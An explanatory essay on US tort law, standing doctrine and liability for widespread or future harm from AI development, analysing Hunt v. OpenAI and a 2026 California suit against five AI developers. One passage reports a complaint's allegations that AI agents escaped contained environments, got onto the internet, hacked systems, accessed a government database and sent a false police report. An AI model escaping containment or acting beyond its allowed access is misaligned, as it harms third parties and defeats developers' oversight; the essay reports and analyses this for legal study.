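# Standing and Liability for Widespread or Future Harm from AI Development

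## What a legal claim needs, and why these harms fit badly

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system hurts someone in the United States, the injured person can sue the company that built it, and the court will mostly apply tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages or issue an order. Judges developed most of this law case by case, and it varies from state to state. It already covers anyone whose activities put other people at risk, so no legislature had to extend it to AI. But it works best when one identifiable person has already hurt another, and widespread harm and future harm from AI development don't fit that pattern.

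Diffuse harm is large in total but small, or hard to prove, for each person who bears it. AI-assisted fraud is an example. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts guided, describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though systematic data on its frequency and severity remain limited. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that if a criminal uses an AI tool to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system.

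Future harm is harm that is threatened but has not happened, including harm that is unlikely but would be very large. The standard example is a biological weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June 2026 report that one of its models had reached that level of capability. As far as the public record shows, nobody has carried out a biological attack with a model's help, so there is no victim to bring a claim.

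### The elements of a tort

The most general tort is negligence, which is roughly carelessness that injures someone. It is also, on Ramakrishnan's reading of existing law, the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, lists four things that the plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove:

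- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. An AI developer owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, whether or not they are its customers.
- **Breach.** The defendant took less care than the duty required.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach (but-for causation), and it was not too remote from the breach or too different in kind from the risk that the breach created (proximate cause).
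- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered an injury that courts recognise. Bodily injury and damaged property qualify. Courts are much less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses, such as lost revenue.

A plaintiff who proves only three of the four loses, so carelessness alone gives nobody a claim. In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1928) considered railway guards who pushed a man onto a moving train and knocked a package from his arms. The package held fireworks, which exploded, and some scales fell on Helen Palsgraf, who was standing well down the platform. She lost because, even if the guards were careless towards the man and his package, they had no reason to foresee danger to her. "Proof of negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do," Cardozo wrote. An AI developer that skips a safety test may likewise have been careless, but if no harm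 follows, nobody has a negligence claim against it.

Some AI cases fit the four elements well enough. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a role-playing chatbot over her son's suicide. A federal court in Florida let her negligence claim go ahead in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. That case had a named victim, a death and a record of conversations with one company's product. Cases of financial loss are harder. Suppose a developer negligently releases an AI sales agent, which then defrauds a customer. Ramakrishnan argues that the customer would have no claim against anyone under existing negligence doctrine, because the duty to avoid causing financial loss is so narrow, and wants courts to widen that duty.

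Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and in part to sellers of defective products. It's unsettled whether either category includes AI models. van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier development (training the most capable general-purpose models) could conceivably count as abnormally dangerous, but they note that courts are reluctant to lengthen the list. In any case, strict liability relieves the plaintiff only of proving breach. Someone with a $3 loss, or with no loss yet, still has to show damage and causation, which diffuse and future harms tend to lack.

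### Remedies, courts and directors

A plaintiff who wins can usually get damages, meaning money. Compensatory damages aim to put the plaintiff back where they were before the injury. In exceptional cases, courts add punitive damages to punish egregious conduct. Both normally require that the injury has already occurred. A court can in principle grant an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before the injury occurs. This makes injunctions more relevant to future harm, but also harder to get.

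The United States has a federal court system and a separate one in each state. Most personal injury suits go to state courts, according to the federal judiciary's table *Jurisdiction of State and Federal Courts*. Federal courts hear a narrower range of cases, including disputes between citizens of different states over more than a set sum. A federal judge can therefore hear an ordinary tort claim, but will still apply state tort law to it. The choice of court matters because federal courts require every plaintiff to show a concrete, personal injury that is actual or imminent, a test that many state courts relax.

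Directors owe their duties, which are separate from any the company owes to outsiders, to the company and its shareholders, so a member of the public injured by a model can't sue for a breach of them. One of these duties, under Delaware law, is to try in good faith to set up and heed a system for monitoring the company's central risks. This duty applies before any harm occurs, which is why lawyers concerned with future harm have taken an interest in it.

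### When is a developer careless?

Reasonable care does not require eliminating all risk. The best-known attempt to say how much care is enough comes from Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. The court had to decide whether the owner was careless in leaving the barge unattended.

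Hand answered that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. In a crowded wartime harbour, with barges constantly on the move, Hand thought it fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

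When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, as many do, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. An invented example, used throughout, shows how this works for AI. Its numbers are not estimates for any real system.

A developer is about to release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage, for an expected loss of $1 billion. The release is also certain to cost 100 million people $3 each, or $300 million in total. For $200 million, the developer could take a precaution that would halve the chance of catastrophe but would not reduce the $3 losses. The precaution's burden, B, is $200 million, and the expected loss it would prevent, P × L, is $500 million. Since B is less than P × L, omitting the precaution is negligent under Hand's formula.

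The developer leaves the precaution out anyway. Before the catastrophe, possibly nobody can sue, because it hasn't injured anyone, and in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 it never will. The people who lost $3 do have a loss, but it's smaller than the fee for filing a claim, and the missing precaution didn't cause it.

In a real dispute the parties would also disagree about P, the probability of catastrophe, which can't be estimated from past accidents when the accident has never happened. This matters because, if the probability without the precaution were below 1 in 25,000, the same precaution would cost more than it saved, and a developer could reasonably skip it.

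### Why it matters whether anyone can sue

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that doesn't pay for the harm it does to outsiders has too little reason to prevent it, and much of the economic case for tort law is that liability hands the bill back. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, made precise when this works. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm if one occurs. Society does best when the company minimises

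x + p(x) × h.

A company that thinks only of its own costs will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that anyone sues after the harm and y is the company's assets. The two expressions match only if a suit is certain and the company can pay in full. Otherwise the company takes too little care. Shavell gave two reasons why q might fall short of 1, namely that the harm is hard to trace to its source or that it is widely dispersed.

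In the invented example, the precaution is worth $500 million to society but only q × $500 million to the developer, where q is the chance of a successful claim. A developer moved by liability alone will therefore buy it only if it thinks q is above 40%. That threshold holds only if the developer could pay $10 trillion, which no company can. For the $3 losses, q is close to zero unless the victims can combine their claims, so liability gives the developer little reason to prevent $300 million of harm. In the model, companies know the risks they create. A company that underestimates those risks will do even less to reduce them.

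Negligence has a further gap, which remains even if every victim sues and wins. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) showed that negligence and strict liability both lead a company to take the right amount of care, provided the courts set the standard correctly, but that negligence leads it to do too much of the risky activity, because a company that has taken due care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Suppose the developer buys the precaution and the release is then worth $300 million to it, but a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe remains, at an expected cost to others of $500 million. Under negligence the developer releases the model because it can ignore that $500 million, whereas fully enforced strict liability would lead it to hold back.

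Ramakrishnan has a good reply to this argument for strict liability. A general-purpose model may also bring large benefits, such as better medical diagnosis, to people who never pay the developer. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all of the harm but receives only part of the benefit. If the release in the example also gave outsiders $1 billion of such benefits, it would be worth making, but strict liability would still block it. Defenders of strict liability answer that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature could aim a subsidy precisely enough, because the developer decides on each capability separately. This seems right about what legislatures can do, but it has less force where the danger comes from one narrow ability, such as designing new pathogens. Some proposals confine strict liability to such abilities.

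### Acting before harm and after it

van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish three points at which the law can influence a developer. A regulator can set safety rules in advance, officials can penalise a company that breaks them, and courts can award damages once someone is hurt. Only the last needs a victim. Duties that someone can enforce before any harm occurs provide what lawyers call ex ante accountability, and in the invented example a rule requiring the $200 million precaution would work whether or not anybody could ever sue.

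*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares liability with regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Differences in knowledge often favour liability. In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator can't see how dangerous each company is, so it sets a single standard to suit the average, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lenient for the most dangerous. Using both methods is usually best, because regulation sets a minimum and the threat of damages pushes the riskier companies above it. But if suits are unlikely enough, or companies' assets small enough relative to the harm, liability adds nothing and only regulation reduces the risk. Diffuse harm and catastrophe both tend towards these conditions.

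Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, which should count in favour of liability. But Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of damages can also discourage developers from investigating risks, because their written findings may become evidence for a future plaintiff. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, adds in its newsletter that juries decide what counted as reasonable care only after the injury, perhaps years later, when the field will have changed. Regulating early is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

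Existing law relies heavily on claims brought after harm has occurred, so the discussion follows the order in which a claimant meets the obstacles. It starts with standing, the right to bring the claim at all, first in federal courts and then in state courts. Damage and causation come next, followed by injunctions and the problem of a defendant that can't pay. A second route is through directors' duties, which shareholders and officials can enforce, and a third is new legislation.

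## Standing in US federal courts

Article III of the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court reads those words as a limit on who may sue. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Court required every plaintiff to show an injury in fact, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct (traceability), and a likelihood that a court order would remedy the injury (redressability). These requirements apply to each claim and each remedy, and the judge must check them even if the defendant doesn't object. A court can therefore dismiss a suit over future harm from AI before considering whether the developer was careless.

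### The three requirements

The Supreme Court has defined what makes an injury in fact concrete, personal, and actual or imminent, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii collected the definitions in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court defined "concrete" as real rather than abstract, and let judges consider whether the harm resembles one that English or American courts have traditionally heard. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a challenge by doctors opposed to abortion to the rules on an abortion drug, the Court said that the injury must affect the plaintiff "in a personal and individual way" and that a "general legal, moral, ideological, or policy objection" is not enough.

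The strictest wording concerns when an injury will occur. Under *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The lawyers, journalists and campaigners who sued feared that the government would intercept their calls to people abroad, and they lost because that injury depended on a long chain of possibilities. The Alliance decision is milder and requires anyone who wants an injunction to show "a sufficient likelihood of future injury". Neither decision gives a numerical threshold for that likelihood.

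A past injury can be tiny and still count as an injury in fact. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2013), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, treated even the price of buying a different soap as enough. In the invented example, each of the 100 million people who lose $3 therefore has an injury in fact.

Traceability fails if the injury results from the independent choice of somebody who isn't in court. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), tyre makers wanted a stricter version of a rule requiring new cars to warn drivers about soft tyres. They argued that a laxer rule would cause more accidents, and that the victims would then sue them. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this causal chain far too weak. AI developers can similarly argue that traceability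 fails whenever a criminal's decision comes between the model and the victim.

### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety campaigner in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in May 2025 after failing for two years to get an AI safety law through the state legislature. He represented himself and brought five claims, all under state law: public nuisance, breach of the public trust, defective design, failure to warn and negligent design. He asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it could show that it had comprehensive safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he called this a pause rather than a permanent ban. OpenAI had itself endorsed most of the measures he wanted, such as devoting 20% of its resources to safety research.

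OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), the company argued that public nuisance law did not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product. It also argued that AI safety was a political question, which courts have no power to decide.

The judge dismissed the case for lack of standing on 17 September 2025, without deciding the political question. Much of the ruling concerns the tentative wording of Hunt's claims. He had written that professional jobs in Hawaii "could" disappear, that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and that they "might" affect military infrastructure. The judge quoted eight such passages, emphasising the tentative word in each, and found that they described possible harms rather than impending ones. Hunt had also quoted warnings from AI experts and OpenAI's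 leaders, but these didn't help him because warnings about risks to humanity don't show that a particular person in Hawaii is about to be hurt.

The complaint would have failed even if it had stated the harms more confidently. The judge also thought the economic and social harms too general to be concrete, and Hunt had not explained why they would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. Hunt answered that he had specialised knowledge of AI safety and had campaigned on it for years. He cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that he read as giving standing to people with such a record. The judge replied that federal courts apply a stricter test, under which understanding a danger does not by itself give someone a personal stake in it, and cited an earlier federal appeal in which a plaintiff's "computer expertise" had not helped establish standing.

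The complaint also failed on redressability. Other companies with comparable systems could have kept operating in Hawaii, so the judge could not see how stopping OpenAI would solve the problems Hunt described. Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court allowed Massachusetts to challenge the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to regulate greenhouse gases, even though nobody knew how much new rules would slow global warming. The Hawaii judge thought that case easy to distinguish. Congress had authorised challenges to the EPA's decisions, and a person with a procedural right of that kind need not meet the normal standards for redressability and immediacy, but no statute gave Hunt such a right.

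The judge's point about rival companies is strong for lost jobs, since an employer who can't use ChatGPT can quickly switch to a competitor. It is weaker for a danger that comes from one model. If one developer's new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping its release removes that chance unless other developers are about to release something equally dangerous. A plaintiff who could tie the danger to one model would have a better answer to the judge's point than Hunt did.

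The judge let Hunt amend all his claims except the one based on the public trust doctrine, which binds only the state. Hunt filed a new complaint and asked for a restraining order, and on 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond (*Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, Mealey's, 2025). OpenAI repeated that the harms were only potential and that an order against one company would not cure them (*OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, Mealey's, 2025). Legal news services do not appear to have reported a ruling since then.

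### Other suits over what AI could do

In *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a similar case brought before Hunt's, a federal judge in California dismissed a complaint that dealt in part with AI's risks to humanity. The judge accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting," a line the Hawaii district court later quoted.

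A federal court in California applied the same reasoning to a more ordinary complaint in *Thele v. Google* (July 2026). Users objected that Google had switched on its Gemini AI features by default in Gmail and other services, where Gemini "could have" picked up financial or medical details. The lawyer Vivian Wen reports on the blog *Inside Class Actions* that the court found no injury because the users did not identify any personal data that Gemini had actually accessed or used. They could not get an injunction either, because anyone worried about the risk could turn the feature off. In a case about a possible AI catastrophe, the first reason would still apply in full, but the second would not, since no setting protects a bystander from someone else's use of a model.

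*Thele* also shows how hard it is to get evidence. Only Google knows what Gemini accessed, and a plaintiff can normally demand a company's records only after the case survives a motion to dismiss. Plaintiffs face the same difficulty in getting evidence about an AI developer's internal safety tests.

Courts have also applied this rule to publishers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024) describes a New York ruling against two news outlets that accused OpenAI of stripping authors' names and similar details from their articles before training on them. The judge held that this caused the outlets no concrete injury unless the works were also disseminated. The federal government can lose this way too. In 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Judge rejects Trump administration bid to block Hawaii climate lawsuit*, a federal judge threw out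 the government's attempt to stop Hawaii from suing oil companies, because Hawaii had not yet filed its suit and the harm the government claimed was speculative.

Imminence is easier to show when a specific person faces a specific threat. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a woman said her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. A California state judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing. Article III did not apply because the case was in state court, but the danger she described fits the word "imminent" because she could say who was at risk, from whom and roughly when.

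### Risk and damages in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

A person who seeks money for having been put at risk faces a further obstacle, which did not apply to the plaintiffs in these cases who asked a court to prevent harm. It comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had marked the files of 8,185 people with misleading alerts that their names were a "potential match" for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The people sued as a group.

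TransUnion had sent credit reports containing a misleading alert about 1,853 class members to outside businesses. The Supreme Court held that they had suffered a concrete harm, similar to defamation. The other 6,332, more than three-quarters of the class, had the same alert in their files, but they had no standing to claim damages for it because TransUnion had not sent it to any potential creditor during the period in question.

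The 6,332 class members also argued that they had been at risk, since TransUnion might have sent out the alerts at any time. According to the court's summary of its decision, which the law firm Severson & Werson republishes, a plaintiff seeking an injunction can rely on a risk of future harm if it is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", but a plaintiff seeking damages must show either that the harm occurred or that exposure to the risk hurt them in some other way.

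If the model in the invented example causes no catastrophe, under *TransUnion* nobody can recover damages in federal court for having been exposed to the risk, however careless the developer was. People also can't easily establish standing by spending money on protection, because under *Clapper* money spent for fear of a harm that isn't certainly impending doesn't count as an injury.

Congress has limited power to change this. The majority wrote that Congress may not "simply enact an injury into existence" (quoted on the legal news site JD Supra). If a federal statute entitled every American to $100 whenever a developer skipped a safety test, lawsuits under it would therefore probably fail in federal court. According to the Federalist Society's summary, Justice Clarence Thomas and three more liberal justices dissented, arguing that the violation of a person's private right has historically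 been a sufficient injury. One more vote for that view would have given Congress much more freedom to decide what counts as an injury.

### Small risks to many people

In an opposing line of cases, judges accepted a small risk as enough for standing because so many people bore it. An organisation can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them would have standing. A large organisation can therefore argue that some member will almost certainly be hurt, even though each one is unlikely to be.

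This worked in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The EPA had allowed farmers to go on using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with nearly half a million members, said that the EPA had allowed too much. The judges at first dismissed the case, after working out that the group could expect to wait about 12,000 years for a member to die as a result. They changed their minds when the EPA's own expert explained that yearly figures were the wrong measure. Over a lifetime, a person's added risk of nonfatal skin cancer was between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000. Multiplied by half a million members, that comes to between two and four cancers, and the judges held that this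 was enough. (The group then lost on the substance of its claim.)

A year later the same court was much less welcoming in the tyre case, where the consumer group Public Citizen also sued, on behalf of 130,000 members. It argued that the government's rule would leave several hundred Americans a year to be injured in crashes that a stricter rule would prevent. The D.C. Circuit objected that nobody could tell which of 300 million people would be injured, or when, and that combining 130,000 speculative claims did not make them less speculative. Its own earlier decisions prevented it from rejecting such arguments entirely, so it asked for more evidence that the rule substantially increased the risk and that the resulting risk was itself substantial. The court considered that evidence in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. NHTSA* (2008) and dismissed the challenge.

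The size of the risk doesn't easily explain the two outcomes. If "several hundred" means 300, each American's added risk of injury is 1 in a million per year, or 1 in 20,000 over 50 years of driving. The 50-year figure is ten times the lowest estimate that the court accepted for skin cancer. The judges did note that they had recognised this kind of argument mainly for environmental harms, but injury in a crash is as real a harm as a tumour. The choice between a yearly and a lifetime figure seems to have mattered more than the size of the risk.

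The Second Circuit takes another approach, at least for food and drugs. It treats present exposure to a serious enough risk as the injury, and weighs both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In 2013 it let NRDC sue to make the government finish regulating triclosan, a chemical that might disrupt hormones, on behalf of a veterinary technician who washed her hands with soap containing it more than fifty times a day. Nobody knew whether triclosan harmed people. The court did not let NRDC sue over a related chemical, triclocarban, because no member had shown direct exposure to it. NRDC feared that the spread of triclocarban would help to breed antibiotic-resistant bacteria, but the court thought this harm too remote, since the bacteria would first have to become resistant and then reach a member.

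A chatbot that a worker has to use every day and that may affect her health resembles the soap. An engineered pandemic is closer to the resistant bacteria, because somebody would have to misuse the model, succeed in making the pathogen and release it before any member was infected. The court also relied on a statute that protects people from drugs of unproven safety, and Congress has passed no comparable statute for AI models.

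### Would the statistics work for AI?

Suppose that an AI safety group with 500,000 members sues the developer in the invented example. The missing precaution would have halved a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, so leaving it out adds a chance of 1 in 20,000. Suppose also that the catastrophe would injure one American in ten. Each member's added risk is then

1/20,000 × 1/10 = 1/200,000,

exactly the lower figure in the methyl bromide case. The expected number of injured members is also the same, at 2.5.

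The average harm is the same for both groups, but a judge who asks whether at least one member will probably be injured would say yes to the environmentalists and no to the AI safety group. Skin cancers occur more or less independently, so with 2.5 expected cases, the chance that at least one member falls ill is about 92%. A catastrophe affects everyone at once or not at all. Leaving out the precaution has a 1 in 20,000 chance of injuring about 50,000 members, and otherwise injures none. The chance that at least one member is hurt is therefore 0.005%, and recruiting more members doesn't raise it.

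The statistical argument suits diffuse harm better. If a missing safeguard led to fraud against one person in 100,000 each year, the same group could expect five victims a year and would almost certainly have at least one. But the group would need evidence for the one-in-100,000 rate. In the methyl bromide case, both sides relied on a quantitative model built by the EPA's expert. There is no accepted equivalent for AI fraud.

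The argument became harder to make after *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), in which the Supreme Court majority refused to accept a statistical likelihood that some unidentified member would be harmed, and required the organisation to name one. A group whose members all face the same risk can name any of them, but it must then show that this person's 1 in 200,000 risk is enough for standing. A group worried about fraud would do better to find a member who has already lost money, if that person can discover that AI was involved.

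### Is the test too strict?

The main argument for strict standing is the separation of powers. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, made this argument in the D.C. Circuit's opinion in the tyre case. He reasoned that almost any government decision slightly raises somebody's risk, or lowers it by less than somebody would like. If a slight risk were enough for standing, nearly anyone could challenge nearly any decision, and judges would make safety policy in place of Congress and the president. He added that people can still sue in tort after an accident, and that Congress can give injured consumers further claims or influence agencies through their budgets.

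The Supreme Court has tried to avoid a result that critics often object to, in which fewer people can sue the wider a harm spreads. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), it let voters sue for information about a lobbying group's political spending, and held that an injury can be widely shared as long as it is concrete. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented but agreed that mass accidents cause no difficulty, since two victims with burnt arms still have different arms. The number of victims is therefore no obstacle once people have been harmed. Standing is harder to show before the harm, which is the only time a lawsuit could prevent a catastrophe, because everyone faces the same risk and nobody can show that they in particular will suffer.

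Kavanaugh's argument applies less to suits against AI developers than to suits against agencies. Courts have long decided tort claims against private companies, and doing so doesn't overrule an official's decision. His suggestion that people sue after the harm occurs also assumes that the victims will survive and the defendant can pay. But part of his argument still applies, because an order to withdraw a widely used model would affect millions of people who aren't in court. A judge who hears only from one worried resident and one company is poorly placed to weigh everyone else's interests.

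The Second Circuit offers a sensible compromise, in which the statute under which people sue, rather than the Constitution, determines how much risk they should have to tolerate. Under this approach, a plaintiff who faces a credible threat of harm from an AI developer could get into court, where the judge could apply Hand's formula to the risk. The plaintiff would still need a claim that state law recognises even when no one has been hurt yet.

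## State courts: nonprofits, attorneys general and public nuisance

Article III binds only federal judges, so state courts may hear cases that a federal court would have to dismiss for lack of an injury in fact, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO Inc. v. Kadish* (1989). Each state decides who can sue in its courts. Texas courts largely copy the federal test. The North Carolina Supreme Court, however, found no injury-in-fact requirement in its state's constitution in *Committee to Elect Dan Forest v. Employees Political Action Committee* (2021), so a plaintiff there needs only a right under state law that the defendant has infringed. California's constitution doesn't confine judges to "cases" and "controversies" either, so its legislature and voters can set a different standing rule for each statute.

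A defendant that prefers federal court can sometimes move the case there, a step called removal. This works only if the plaintiff could have sued in federal court, usually because the claim depends on federal law or because the parties are citizens of different states. Removal doesn't help a company much against a claim over future harm, because a federal judge who finds that the plaintiff lacks standing has no jurisdiction and must send the case back to state court. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Hawaii and other western states, applied that rule in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016). If Tamlyn Hunt had sued OpenAI in a Hawaii state court and OpenAI had removed the case, the finding that he lacked standing would have sent it back to state court.

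Defendants normally can't remove a case from their home state's courts to federal court just because the plaintiff comes from somewhere else. AI companies based in California therefore usually need a question of federal law to remove a case filed there, and plaintiffs can try to avoid raising one by relying on state law alone.

### The suit against five AI companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the child safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI, and Public Citizen, which had earlier lost the tyre case in the D.C. Circuit. One of their lawyers is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

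The nonprofits want an injunction rather than damages. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they have asked the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. On that description, people could keep using the models they already have. In this respect, the request is milder than Hunt's, which would have cut off access to ChatGPT for everyone in Hawaii.

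The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The plaintiff doesn't have to be a competitor. A practice counts as unlawful if it breaks some other law, so private plaintiffs can use the statute to enforce laws they couldn't enforce directly. A judge can also issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in such a practice, which suits a claim about future harm.

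Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the complaint, lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
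- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The last two have the best evidence. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from supposedly protected environments inside OpenAI, got onto the internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI allegedly took days to notice. The nonprofits say several developers were later investigating thousands of similar events. In their examples, agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

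These incidents let the nonprofits avoid one weakness of Hunt's complaint, which described only possible harms. The nonprofits can say that AI agents have already broken into computers, but they can't yet show that the incidents are close to the catastrophe they want to prevent. A bypassed paywall is some evidence that a developer doesn't fully control its agents, but weak evidence that the next model will help to cause a pandemic. So the incidents are better support for an order about how companies test and contain their agents than for a freeze on all progress.

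The nonprofits also avoided part of Hunt's redressability problem by suing five leading developers together, but other developers, including foreign ones, would still be free to continue.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response filed in court.

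### Standing through money spent

Until 2004, anyone could bring a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. Some law firms abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations and then offering to settle. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which limited private claims to people who have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" as a result of the unfair competition. That seems to rule out a private suit over a catastrophe that hasn't occurred.

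The nonprofits argue that they have already lost money. As Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address harms that the companies' models could cause. This argument relies on the California Supreme Court's decision in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who sent too many patients to clinics outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, used staff time to investigate the policy and advise its members. The court held that an organisation loses money or property when it spends resources, including staff time, responding to a practice that threatens its mission. The two main conditions are that the mission is genuine and predates the dispute, and that the spending is separate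 from the cost of the lawsuit.

Suppose that, in the invented example, a public health charity spent $50,000 helping hospitals prepare for misuse of the developer's model. Nobody could sue in federal court over the future harm itself, and under *Clapper* a federal court would probably not count the charity's spending as an injury either. In California, the charity would have a good argument under *Aetna* that the spending gives it standing. The 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would matter only later, when the judge decided whether the release was unlawful.

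The defendants have some decent replies. One is that federal standing law has become stricter since 2023, and California's rule should too. In the Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine case, the doctors' organisations also pointed to the money they had spent opposing the abortion drug rules, and the US Supreme Court answered that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The *Aetna* court had drawn on older, more generous federal decisions, and Proposition 64's statement of purpose refers to "the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". But a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow *Aetna* until the California Supreme Court changes the rule.

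They can also ask what each group would otherwise have done with the money. This question is harder for the Alliance for Secure AI, which exists to work on AI risk and might have spent the same amount on it anyway. A children's charity that postponed a planned campaign so that it could respond to a new model has a clearer loss. The loss must also result from the practice that the plaintiff challenges. Money spent responding to current models isn't obviously a loss caused by developing future ones, although the groups can reply that they are responding to the companies' announced plans.

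At least one of the four nonprofits will probably get past this stage if its accounts show real spending unconnected with the lawsuit. Showing that the companies have done anything unlawful will be harder, and for this the nonprofits rely mainly on public nuisance.

### What makes a nuisance public

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. Traditional examples are blocking a road and polluting a river. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1979), a summary of case law that judges often follow, lists factors for courts to consider: how seriously the conduct interferes with public health, safety or convenience, whether a statute forbids it, and whether its effects will last. Judges also weigh the harm against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct. This weighing matters a lot for AI because a company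 can cite benefits such as medical research or cheaper software.

Public nuisance is better suited to diffuse harm than most torts are. California's Civil Code defines it as something that affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons", even if some suffer more than others. A court can therefore consider the total harm rather than each person's share. The nonprofits' case follows the Code's wording fairly closely. Swenson reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and of interfering with the use of property, such as computer systems.

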